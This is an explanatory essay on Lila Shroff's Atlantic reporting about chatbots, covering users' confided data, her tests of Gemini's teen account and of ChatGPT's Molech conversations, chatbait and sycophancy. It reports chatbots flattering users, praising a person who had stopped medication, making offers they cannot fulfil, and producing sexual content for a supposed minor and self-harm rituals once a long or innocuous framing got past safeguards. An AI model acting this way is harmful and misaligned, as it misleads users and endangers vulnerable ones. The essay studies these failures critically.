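# Lila Shroff's Atlantic reporting on how chatbots treat their users

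## Shroff's articles and why people confide in chatbots

Lila Shroff writes about artificial intelligence for The Atlantic, a US magazine. Between October 2024 and December 2025, she published several articles about chatbots, programs that answer typed messages in ordinary language, and what happens to the people who talk to them. The articles cover ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and its competitors. All of these products run on large language models (LLMs), which developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, then train further to act as assistants.

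Shroff was the magazine's assistant editor for science, technology and health when the first article came out, according to USC ICT's *Jonathan Gratch Quoted in The Atlantic on ChatGPT* (2024). She also belongs to Gen Z, an age group that AI companies are trying to attract. She discussed this with the podcast host Corrine in *The Atlantic’s Lila Shroff on the Gen Z lifestyle subsidy*. The "Gen Z lifestyle subsidy" is the companies' practice of offering college students discounts on premium chatbots.

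Five of her articles matter here:

- The Atlantic's *Shh, ChatGPT. That’s a Secret* (October 2024), on the personal details people type into chatbots and what those details are worth
- *Sexting With Gemini* (July 2025), a test of how Google's chatbot treats a teenager's account
- *ChatGPT Gave Instructions for Murder, Self-Mutilation, and Devil Worship* (July 2025), a test of OpenAI's chatbot with the result in the title
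- *Chatbait Is Taking Over the Internet* (September 2025), on the offers, questions and unprompted messages by which chatbots keep a conversation going
- *The People Outsourcing Their Thinking to AI* (December 2025), on people who consult AI almost constantly

Other Atlantic writers have covered the same subject. In *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*, Wong reported on an MIT study of how chatbots might contribute to mental-health breakdowns, and Damon Beres wrote *Get a Real Friend*.

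The Atlantic entered a corporate partnership with OpenAI in 2024, which Shroff's articles disclose. The deal allows OpenAI to train its models on the magazine's archive, as The Atlantic's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, discussed in The Verge's *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* (2024). An Atlantic article that Holmes (2026) reposted to a mailing list calls it a "content-licensing agreement", which is probably plainer. The deal gives the publisher a financial interest in a company its reporters cover. However, the October 2024 article does not seem soft on OpenAI, and it puts the disclosure right after a passage on The New York Times' lawsuit against the company.

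### Human feedback, sycophancy and safeguards

After its first training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers fix much of this with human-feedback training, which adjusts the model towards answers that people rate highly. Usually, people see two answers to the same message and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. This training fits the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B equals 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead means that about 88 percent of people should prefer A. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to write high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

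The score measures what raters liked, which is close to, but not the same as, what is true or useful. If raters even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns this preference and the chatbot's training amplifies it. The result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or good advice. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports this tendency in five leading assistants. It also reports that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering and agreeable. The company said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this had weakened the signal holding sycophancy in check. Commercial pressure also encourages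 sycophancy. In a podcast published by The Atlantic, the reporter Kashmir Hill described OpenAI tuning ChatGPT to be more engaging and more sycophantic as it competed for daily users.

Safeguards are the training, filters and rules meant to stop a chatbot from producing harmful content. Developers train the model on examples of requests it should refuse or redirect. Separate programs can also scan the user's messages and the chatbot's answers and block some of them. Standing instructions, which the user does not normally see, set limits for a particular product or age group. None of these safeguards is fully reliable. Training makes a model tend to refuse harmful requests, but an unusual framing or a long conversation can weaken that tendency. A filter strict enough to catch every bad request would also block legitimate requests from nurses, novelists and worried parents. Shroff got past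 safeguards of this kind in both of her July 2025 tests.

### The man in Washington State

Shroff's October 2024 article opens with a man in Washington State whose wife had decided to file for divorce. In the spring of 2024 he told ChatGPT that he was depressed and still loved her. He asked for help writing a letter to post on their bedroom door that would protest her decision and stress his guilt and shame at not having been a better husband and father. In another message he requested an epic poem that might persuade her to stay, and he told ChatGPT to avoid anything cheesy.

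Shroff found him in WildChat, a data set of one million ChatGPT conversations that researchers gathered, with the users' consent, to learn how people use the chatbot. Plenty of it is homework and marketing copy, but she also came across a minor worried about possible legal charges, a girl unhappy with the sound of her laugh, and a school case manager who described the learning disabilities of specific students.

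These disclosures are more striking because the users had agreed to let researchers collect what they typed. The users consented only for themselves, and neither the students nor the wife in Washington had agreed to the collection.

One anecdote cannot show how typical such cases are, and Shroff concedes that the man may have been playing around. Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues studied WildChat more systematically in *Trust No Bot* (2024). They found personally identifiable information in 48 percent of translation requests and 16 percent of code-editing requests, where nobody would think of themselves as confiding. They also found that software for spotting names and addresses misses much of what is sensitive, such as sexual preferences or drug use. People who accept a free chatbot in return for their data may not be typical users, but if they are less private than others, that is unlikely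 to be just an accident of this data set. The finding about translation also does not depend on anyone wanting to unburden themselves.

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Shroff that ordinary uses of chatbots, such as personal advice or help with a résumé, can lead people to reveal more "than they ever would have to any individual website previously". People have reason to keep a web search to a few words, because one that is too specific finds little. But a chatbot's answer generally improves with every detail the user adds, so people willingly paste in medical reports and screenshots of text conversations with an ex. The man in Washington, for example, had to describe his marriage to get a letter about it.

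That explains how much detail people give, but not why they give it so easily. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Shroff's colleague Charlie Warzel that he had been "positively surprised" by how willing people were to share very personal things, and that some may be more comfortable telling a chatbot than a friend. Jonathan Gratch, who teaches computer science and psychology at the University of Southern California, told Shroff that people try to hide their weaknesses around others, which is called impression management, and that they do this less with a machine because they do not feel that it is judging them.

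Gratch's explanation is that people open up to chatbots because the listener is not a person. In *Turing's Tricksters*, a response to Shroff's article, Mishra (2024) takes nearly the opposite view, that people open up because the chatbot seems like one. In this account, people cannot help reading intentions and human qualities into things, even geometric shapes moving on a screen, and a fluent chatbot triggers the same reflex.

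An older experiment suggests that the two can both be right. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had people talk about themselves to an animated interviewer on a screen. Some believed that a human was operating the character, others that it ran by itself. The second group reported less fear of disclosing things and less effort to manage the impression they made, and they showed sadness more openly. The character looked human in both conditions, and only the belief about who controlled it differed. A chatbot similarly replies as an attentive person would, while the user assumes that nobody is there. That assumption is a problem for the man in Washington because a company keeps his words, even if the model does not judge him.

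### What companies do with the transcripts

The most immediate use of these conversations is to train later models. Companies commonly retain chats for this purpose, which carries some risk that a model will repeat one user's secret to another. Shroff noted that many firms had banned chatbots for that reason. Training on users' chats has since become more common. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, did not train on consumers' chats by default until the autumn of 2025, when it began to do so unless users opted out.

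Shroff treated the exposure of individual chats as rare. She listed two security flaws in ChatGPT, both since fixed, and the possibility that police might use chat logs as they use search histories, but thought that the man in Washington probably didn't need to worry about seeing his in court. He probably still doesn't, but exposure has become less rare. In October 2025, federal prosecutors cited a suspect's ChatGPT prompts in charging him with starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. The next month, a judge in the Times lawsuit ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed.

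Shroff's main warning was about advertising. In October 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were still reluctant to carry ads. Her one working example was Snapchat, which had announced a year earlier that it would personalize ads using conversations with its My AI chatbot. Someone who asked My AI about electric guitars might get a sponsored link to Fender. Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, told her it was hard to imagine generative AI escaping the business model of the rest of the internet. She pointed out that for a large company, even a one percent change in people's willingness to click is worth a lot of money.

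This has held up. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) describes a reversal at OpenAI, whose chief executive had once called mixing ads and AI "unsettling". The essay dates the race for behavioral data to the launch of ChatGPT's search feature in late 2024 and of OpenAI's own browser in October 2025. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest plans, matching them to the topic of the conversation. Anthropic said the same month that Claude would stay ad-free.

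Chatbots now carry advertising based on conversations. The ads are closer to the milder of Shroff's predictions, labeled links like those beside search results. OpenAI says that advertisers do not see users' chats, that ads do not change the answers, and that it keeps ads away from subjects such as mental health. If those rules work as described, the man in Washington would not find a divorce lawyer's offer under his poem. However, OpenAI set the rules itself and can change them.

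Shroff's darker prediction was that a chatbot might use people's private information to manipulate them. The evidence was an OpenAI test in which one model tried to persuade another, GPT-4o, to make a payment in a simulated game. Before safety measures, a new model succeeded more than 25 percent of the time. Shroff reasoned that a model able to sway GPT-4o might also sway people. That inference is weak because GPT-4o had no money to lose and no reason to be suspicious.

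Experiments on people are better evidence, but their results conflict on how much personal information helps a model persuade. Francesco Salvi and colleagues found in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) that the model out-argued human opponents more often than not when it had a few facts about the person, such as age and political affiliation. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) and found that personal information added little compared with training a model to persuade. Neither experiment tested a model that had months of someone's confessions, or one that was trying to sell something. On present evidence, the manipulation Shroff feared is possible, but it may depend less on users' secrets than she supposed.

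Her article did not cover what happens to the transcripts when the company holding them fails. Character.AI let people talk to invented companions, a use that invites more intimacy than résumé help does. Investors had once valued the company at over $1 billion, but it announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. A bankrupt company has to raise money for its creditors from its assets, which here included the chats. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of the chats, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

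The chats went up for sale despite the objection. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, which still needs the court's approval. According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will keep running and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The bid covers the whole platform, so it puts no separate price on the conversations, and $32 million is a modest sum for everything. A different company will hold the transcripts of adults who confided in the characters.

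## Two tests of chatbot safeguards

### An account for a 13-year-old

Google gives teenagers a version of its Gemini chatbot with extra protections. In the spring of 2025, Shroff, who was 23, opened a Google account for an invented 13-year-old named Jane, and Google automatically gave Jane the teen version. Shroff then asked the chatbot for sexual talk, as she recounts in The Atlantic's *Sexting with Gemini* (2025).

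Gemini refused at first, but Shroff soon got it to write explicit messages, and it invited Jane to contribute her own. In another test the next day, it role-played sex with Jane. When Shroff asked for a rape scene, it wrote one with Jane as the victim. Google's policy bars Gemini from producing erotic content for users of any age, so the chatbot broke the general rule as well as the stricter one for teenagers.

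A Google spokesman told Shroff that her examples were "far from typical" and had required "specific techniques and multiple attempts". Shroff replied that, apart from one simple ploy, she had only sent short, informal messages. Most teenagers' chats with Gemini probably look nothing like Jane's, but Shroff's experience suggests that a 13-year-old who tried could easily get similar responses.

Google added protections after hearing from Shroff. A couple of weeks later she tried again, from Jane's account and from a new account, also for a supposed 13-year-old, and Gemini refused each time. This is only weak evidence that the problem was gone, because Gemini had also refused one of the repeated requests in the spring, and a few refusals cannot show how it would respond to a differently worded request.

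### Questions about Molech

The following week, Shroff published *ChatGPT Gave Instructions for Murder, Self-Mutilation, and Devil Worship* (2025) in The Atlantic, about conversations that began much more innocently. A man watching a show that mentioned Molech, a Canaanite god associated with child sacrifice, asked ChatGPT for background. The answers alarmed him enough that he contacted the magazine, which agreed not to name him because he feared professional consequences. Shroff and two colleagues then held separate chats on free and paid versions of ChatGPT and got very similar results.

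Shroff and her colleagues began with innocuous requests, such as to learn more about Molech. ChatGPT then gave them instructions for rituals that involved self-injury, and when Shroff wrote that she was nervous, it encouraged her. One colleague asked whether a person could honorably end someone else's life. "Sometimes, yes. Sometimes, no," ChatGPT answered, citing ancient sacrifices, and it advised how to treat the person being killed.

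OpenAI's policy forbids ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. When Shroff asked ChatGPT directly for instructions for hurting herself, it gave her information about a crisis line. She sent OpenAI portions of the conversations and requested an interview, but the company declined the interview.

### Why a safeguard holds in one setting and fails in another

The crisis-line answer shows that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to handle self-harm, and that the training worked when the request was plain. A direct request for self-harm instructions closely resembles the examples that teach a model to refuse. A question about an ancient god looks like homework, and the next question looks like a natural follow-up. A conversation can therefore reach material the developer would never have allowed at the start, without any single message looking much like those examples.

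Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt described two general weaknesses of this kind in *Jailbroken* (2023). First, safety training covers a narrower range of situations than the model's initial training, which used an enormous variety of text. The model can therefore be fluent in a style or setting where it has learned little about refusing. Second, developers train a model towards several goals at once, such as following instructions, continuing a text plausibly and avoiding harm. These goals usually agree, but they can conflict in a role-play or ritual. After several pages of ritual, for example, the most plausible continuation is more ritual, and a hotline number would be out of character.

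Longer conversations make this worse. In the *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), Torney, an AI specialist at the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, told a Senate subcommittee that a growing conversation pushes the safety instructions out of the model's working memory. That can happen, but a model can also keep its instructions and give them less weight relative to the conversation that follows. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of ChatGPT's safety training may degrade over a long exchange.

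Refusing the whole subject would prevent some of these failures, but it would also turn away a student of ancient religion. The teen version of Gemini is an easier case because Google had already decided that it should produce no erotica, even in fiction.

Shroff guesses that the rituals came from online material about demonic self-mutilation in ChatGPT's training text. Louise Matsakis suggested in WIRED that some of the ritual material came from the tabletop war game Warhammer 40,000, whose universe has a planet called Molech. If so, the original text may have been harmless, because a player reading a rulebook knows that the blood rites are part of a game. A ChatGPT user gets similar words without that context. Shroff makes a related point about Wikipedia and YouTube, where readers can judge material by the site it appears on and report it if it is dangerous, while nobody else sees a private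 chat.

Alan Jacobs, who teaches humanities at Baylor University, responded to the article by asking Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot why chatbots will hail Satan or help with a sacrifice to Molech but never tell people that Jesus Christ is their Lord. He admitted the question was "slightly unfair". He thought Claude's answer was the most honest and ChatGPT's was boilerplate. When pressed, Copilot attributed the difference to overcorrection on mainstream religion and undercorrection on fringe material. That is plausible, since developers expect arguments about Christianity and Islam, and probably few had prepared for requests about Molech. But chatbots have no special knowledge of why their developers trained them as they did, so Copilot's answer is weak evidence.

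Shroff calls the industry's way of dealing with such failures a "whack-a-mole approach to product safety". Someone reports a bad conversation, the company blocks that kind of conversation, and the next failure turns up elsewhere. Google's response to her Gemini test fits the description. The approach has some value, since each report gives the developer new examples to train on, and no company can list in advance everything users might type. However, it leaves the public, including children, to discover some failures.

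### How much the tests prove

One bad conversation proves that a safeguard can fail, but not how often it does. Shroff acknowledges this in the ChatGPT article, where she writes that very few queries are likely to lead so easily to such material.

The ChatGPT test is the stronger of the two. Four people separately got similar results, which makes a fluke unlikely and suggests that conversations about Molech went wrong fairly often at that time. But three of the four knew what they were looking for, and hardly anyone asks about Molech. The Gemini test had one tester, who was trying to get past the protections. Neither test involved a vulnerable user or documented an injury. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog, lists minors as the alleged victims in *Incident 1157*, its entry on the Gemini test, although the only person in the conversation was an adult reporter.

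Even rare failures matter in a product as widely used as ChatGPT. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At a hypothetical rate of one in ten million, 250 prompts a day would lead to something like the Molech rituals. Nobody outside the company could have supplied the real rate.

Shroff also cites two earlier investigations, which make her results harder to dismiss as a fluke. TechCrunch registered several ChatGPT accounts to fake minors and was able to generate erotic content with them. OpenAI blamed a bug and released an update. The Wall Street Journal investigated Meta's chatbots for several months after learning that Meta employees had raised concerns internally, and its test accounts for minors could also engage in sexual role-play. The Journal had more evidence than Shroff did, because the employees' warnings suggest that Meta knew of the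 risk beforehand.

Meta changed its chatbots after the Journal's report, according to *Meta changes AI chatbots after report* (Nusca, 2025). Its spokesperson told Shroff that the new measures would hinder people who want to "spend hours manipulating our products into extreme use cases". Like Google's reply, this emphasized the tester's effort. The objection is fair against a claim about typical use, but weaker when the product is for teenagers, who have plenty of time to spend on it.

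Common Sense Media tested the teen version of Gemini more broadly and rated its overall risk "High" in *Gemini with Teen Protections* (September 2025). But Gemini did well on the behavior that Shroff had reported. It consistently refused sexual and romantic role-play, and it told teenagers clearly that it was a computer and not a friend.

The high rating was mostly due to how Gemini handled mental health. The testers held long conversations on 13 subjects, including depression, eating disorders and psychosis. Gemini responded well when a short message stated the problem openly, but it missed the same symptoms when they emerged gradually. In one exchange, a tester posing as a teenager wrote that other people could hear their thoughts. Gemini identified this as a possible delusion and urged the user to see a professional. When the tester insisted that nothing was wrong, Gemini apologized and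 dropped the subject, a sycophantic response that could do real damage to a user with delusions.

The testers also found that Gemini gave 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds the same answers, and they concluded that it was essentially the adult product with added filters. The web edition of Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections* reports other unsuitable material, including instructions for obtaining illegal drugs, which the testers found easily and without trying to trick the chatbot. This finding undercuts Google's defense more than Shroff's test does, because the testers used no "specific techniques" that Google could blame.

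Common Sense Media campaigns for restrictions on children's use of AI, and its testers look for failures, but it sometimes publishes rates. In its tests of Meta AI with teen accounts, only about one in five conversations that clearly involved self-harm or suicide led to an appropriate crisis response, according to Torney. The testers designed these conversations, so the rate may be different for real teenagers, but one in five is far too low when the warning signs were explicit. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated model behaved as intended in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77 percent for the previous version. Companies can run such tests on a larger scale than any magazine could, but they also choose the conversations and decide what counts as a pass.

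### Chatbots for children

Shroff used the Gemini test to raise a larger question about growing up with chatbots. In May 2025, Google began releasing a version of Gemini for children under 13, the first chatbot a major company had offered specifically to children. Shroff could not test this version because Google was still rolling it out.

Shroff takes the benefits seriously. A chatbot can explain why we dream to a child who would get little from a philosophy encyclopedia, and with voice mode the child doesn't need to be able to read. Teachers in Miami, where the public schools had made Gemini available to more than 100,000 high school students, used it to simulate conversations with historical figures. Ying Xu, who studies children and AI at Harvard, was unsure about the long-term effects but told Shroff that a version designed for children was progress, since they were already using chatbots.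 Google argues in *5 new ways we're helping students and young people learn and grow* that AI can help with learning and creativity "with the right guardrails".

Naomi Aguiar, an expert on children's relationships with chatbots at Oregon State University, agreed that the technology could do children a lot of good but worried that companies weren't using it that way. Young children are less able than adults to notice when a chatbot is confidently wrong, and they may confide in it more readily. Lauren Girouard-Hallam, a developmental psychologist at the University of Michigan, told Shroff that children under seven sometimes think of smart speakers as friends they can tell secrets to. Shroff imagines a cartoon companion that grows up with the child, remembers everything, and eventually knows more about the child than the parents do.

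Consent was a more immediate problem. Google emailed parents that Gemini would soon be available to their children and that they could turn it off. In *Potential COPPA Violations in Google's Rollout of AI Chatbot Gemini to Children* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center and dozens of other groups argued that this probably broke US law. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get verifiable parental consent before collecting a young child's data, and letting parents opt out does not meet that requirement. The groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate and Google to halt the release.

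The most serious case in Shroff's article involves Character.AI, which at the time let users as young as 13 chat with invented companions. In February 2024, a ninth grader in Orlando, Florida, killed himself after months of messaging its chatbots. Some of the messages were sexual, and he had discussed his suicidal thoughts with one of the characters. Five months later, Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology in a multibillion-dollar deal.

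His mother sued both companies, alleging that they were responsible for his death. Google said that it had no role in creating or managing the app and had used none of the technology in its own products. Character.AI would not discuss the lawsuit with Shroff, but it had introduced new safety features for minors. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18 that November, less than a year before its bankruptcy. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death.

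Shroff argues that "the market rewards speed of release more than child safety", though she does not accuse companies of wanting to hurt children. Several companies sell similar chatbots, and the one that wins over children now may keep them as adults, so a company that waits risks losing customers. Releasing a chatbot too early mainly harms users, and much of that harm stays hidden in private conversations. In the ChatGPT article, she quotes Sam Altman on OpenAI's new agent, a version of ChatGPT that can shop and book hotels. Altman warned of the risks but thought it important to "begin learning from contact with reality". Shroff interprets this to mean that the public will find out how dangerous the product is when it hurts people.

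This account of incentives is persuasive, but her tests can't establish it. A slower company might have missed the same failures, since some of them come from the way language models work. Google's later actions in schools are better evidence.

### Gemini in schools

In August 2026, Google added a Gemini tab for students of all ages to Google Classroom, its platform for assignments and course materials. Until then, Gemini had been on by default there only for students 18 and over. Jiang (2026) explained in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* that the change covered districts that had already given students access to the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, but not those that had switched Gemini off. Google said that it had announced the plan in June and that administrators could turn the chatbot off at any time, but the principal of an Ohio high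 school told Jiang that he had learned of the change from a news story.

Google made this change after Common Sense Media rated Gemini K–12, the version for schools, "High Risk" in January 2026. According to Torney, in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, Gemini K–12 still missed signs of psychosis and mania, and it treated a sixth grader and a high school senior alike. The group had found much the same faults in the teen version four months earlier. Schools could not switch off only the conversations about mental health. Common Sense Media (2026) advised direct supervision for children aged 6 to 12, which is difficult in a classroom where every child has a laptop.

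Google's competitors were more cautious, which counts against Shroff's claim that the market rewards speed, if it is meant to apply to every company. Jiang reports that Microsoft's Copilot is off by default for school students and unavailable to those under 13. OpenAI's free workspace for teachers excludes students, and Anthropic bars minors from using Claude. But more than 150 million students and teachers use Google's Classroom, so Google had much more to gain than its competitors from changing a default.

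On November 3, 2026, Google reversed course and announced that from early 2027, Gemini and several related products will be off for students from kindergarten through high school until an administrator turns them on. Google said it had listened to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers. Outside pressure can evidently slow a release, at least when the product is already in classrooms.

Under the new policy, Google Search will be among the products that are "entirely off" by default, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*, and a school that refuses the AI tools will also lose Search. In *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*, McNeal (2026) reports Google's explanation that the two are "deeply integrated" and expects some schools to accept the AI reluctantly to keep Search.

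Search is no safer than the other half of the package. Torney reports that Common Sense Media's institute gave Search's AI features the worst possible rating, "Unacceptable Risk". The features completed all 180 homework assignments the testers tried, and they failed in all five categories of severe harm, including missed suicide risk.

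## How chatbots keep a conversation going

*Chatbait Is Taking Over the Internet*, which Shroff published in September 2025, looks at harmless conversations that went on longer than they needed to, whereas her tests that July dealt with material that chatbots should have refused to produce. When she asked ChatGPT for help with a migraine, it gave her some tips and offered another remedy. As the conversation went on, the cures it promised became shorter and shorter.

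Shroff's word "chatbait" plays on clickbait, headlines that withhold something to get people to click. ChatGPT's offers worked in much the same way, because it could have included any faster migraine cure in its first answer.

Shroff clicked through the profiles of 20 of Meta's chatbots on Instagram, and all 20 messaged her first, she writes in a passage that NextDraft's *All Talk and No Trousers* reprints. "Hey, babe. Miss me?" one asked. Days later, her phone alerted her that a chatbot called "bestie" wanted to chat.

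Gemini and Claude used chatbait less than ChatGPT did, which suggests that it depends on how a company trains its model. Chatbait also seems to have increased. OpenAI has a public archive of its older and newer models' answers to the same prompts, and Shroff found more follow-up offers in the newer models' answers. The archive is better evidence than her own chats because anyone can check it, although OpenAI chose the prompts.

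ChatGPT also offered a link to a playlist, which it couldn't make. Training on human feedback may explain this. In that training, people compare two answers. They see the offer at the end of one and may like it, but they usually don't see what happens when a user accepts, so a model can learn to make attractive offers without learning which ones it can fulfill.

ChatGPT had already followed this pattern in the Molech conversations. Shroff reported in The Atlantic that it kept proposing more rites and documents and told the journalists what to type to receive them. When one of her colleagues said that ChatGPT would make a good cult leader, it offered another ritual, meant to protect the colleague from blindly following any voice, including ChatGPT's own.

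### Why a company might want longer conversations

Shroff gives commercial reasons why chatbots prolong conversations. Longer conversations supply more training data for future models. People who talk for longer also tend to reveal more about themselves, which companies can use to make the chatbot's replies more compelling. Finally, long conversations "might translate into greater product loyalty later on".

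The companies' policies support the first step, since most reserve the right to train on consumers' chats. But a few more messages about a migraine are probably worth little to a company that receives billions of prompts a day. The second step is an inference, but a safe one, because people disclose so much even in routine requests. The third is more speculative. Shroff cites a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, that heavily personalized products can become addictive. ChatGPT can draw on a user's past conversations, but it is less clear how much more compelling this makes it. The last step is a conjecture, which Shroff acknowledges by writing "might."

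Shroff's chats show what the chatbots did, but not why they did it. In July, she wrote that her experiments suggested ChatGPT's "top priority is to keep people engaged in conversation" by cheering them on, but that claim is too strong. When she asked directly about self-harm, ChatGPT gave her a crisis line, which does little to prolong a chat. A model trained on people's approval could also flatter users and make endless offers even if no one at OpenAI had decided to make conversations longer.

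There is some evidence that Meta intends its chatbots to keep users engaged. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that guidelines for contractors training Meta's chatbots to message people unprompted listed user retention as one of the aims. Meta said that follow-up messages let people continue exploring topics that interest them. It also said that a chatbot would follow up only if the user had sent it at least five messages in the previous 14 days, and would stop if the user ignored the first follow-up. Those limits are sensible, but they apply to follow-ups and seem to allow the greetings that Shroff received after only looking at profiles.

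A month before the chatbait article, OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), "Our goal isn't to hold your attention," and added that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also wrote that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and that it hopes satisfied users will subscribe "for the long haul". So OpenAI denies measuring success by the length of conversations but openly wants the loyalty in Shroff's last step. These goals differ, since a chatbot that solved every problem in one message could still earn that loyalty.

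Follow-up offers are often useful, as Shroff grants. A question about symptoms or medication can improve advice about a migraine, and many users don't know what a chatbot can do until it offers. A reasonable test is whether the user would want the extra material and whether the chatbot can provide it. The playlist link clearly fails this test, and the migraine cures probably do too, since someone in pain would want the quickest remedy first. A high acceptance rate wouldn't prove that an offer is useful, because people also click on clickbait.

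Another objection is that long chats are expensive. Each reply draws on the whole conversation, so if exchanges are equally long, the tenth reply draws on about ten times as much text as the first. Developers save intermediate results to avoid repeating most of the work, but a long chat still costs more than a short one. When Shroff wrote her article, ChatGPT carried no ads and subscribers paid a flat fee, so an extra exchange brought OpenAI no immediate revenue.

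This is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI wanted long conversations for their own sake. It is a weaker objection to the argument about loyalty, because technology companies often lose money on users for years to keep them. Some ChatGPT plans also now carry ads, so a longer conversation can give the company more chances to show one.

### Returning users and the April 2025 update

The best evidence on how OpenAI weighed usage against safety comes from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The two New York Times reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

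In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, told the reporters that this was controversial because researchers did not see why it mattered whether people used what they had built. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure. OpenAI was then preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and tested several versions on some of its users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back daily.

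The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off. It pushed too hard to keep the conversation going, and it praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway on April 25.

Users complained at once. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. Other answers were more dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT praised the user for speaking the truth "so clearly and powerfully".

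OpenAI decided within two days to withdraw the update. It said it had given too much weight to users' feedback. It also admitted that it had not tested specifically for sycophancy before the release, although its published rules prohibited sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

The withdrawal only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI went back to its March version, which was better at math, science and coding than the one before it but was also one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman had complained were too sycophantic. It remained the default until August.

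This history supports Shroff's argument more than her own chats do. OpenAI's staff noticed chatbait in a model before its release, and the company chose that model partly because people returned to it more often. But the measure that prevailed was daily return, not conversation length, and nothing in the employees' accounts suggests that OpenAI wanted longer chats for training data. The last step of her argument now has good evidence, while the others remain plausible.

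OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement", and it made ChatGPT safer later that year. In October 2025, though, Turley told all employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal to increase daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A company can pursue that goal responsibly, but OpenAI had pursued similar numbers in April.

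### What flattery does to the user

Other people also like flattering chatbots, as OpenAI's testers did. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study in *Science* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The 11,587 prompts included ordinary requests for advice and descriptions of harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

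Two thousand of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked cases where the forum had voted against the poster, and the models still took the poster's side 51 percent of the time. In one case, a visitor to a park without trash cans had left trash hanging on a tree branch. O'Brien (2026) reports in *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’* that ChatGPT blamed the park and called the visitor "commendable" for looking for a can.

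Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum that they were at fault. In the third, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which the researchers had made sycophantic for only some of them.

People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than the others did, and were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where willingness to make amends fell by 21 to 28 percent. Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference, and neither did telling participants that a person had written the reply. Participants still trusted the sycophantic replies more, rated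 them as better and were more inclined to return to the model that gave them.

The researchers measured intentions after a single exchange, so it is unclear how many people would have skipped a real apology or come back. In the imagined disputes, they compared flattery with replies that found the user at fault, so some of the difference may be because criticism made people more contrite. Still, the live-chat result is worrying because it came from short conversations about people's own lives. The study did not test follow-up offers, so it is relevant to Shroff's claim about loyalty but not to chatbait itself.

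Companies could reply that they are giving people what they want. Julia Freeland Fisher, an education researcher, says in Axios' *AI sycophancy* that people who constantly risk being judged online will naturally want some psychological safety with a chatbot. That is a good reason for chatbots to be warm, but a poor one for them to tell people they were right when they weren't. Someone who asks for an outside opinion presumably wants an honest one, and participants could not easily tell that they weren't getting it.

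In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Dana Calacci says that sycophancy tends to increase the longer someone interacts with a model. Calacci studies the social effects of AI at Pennsylvania State University.

### AI psychosis and the death of Adam Raine

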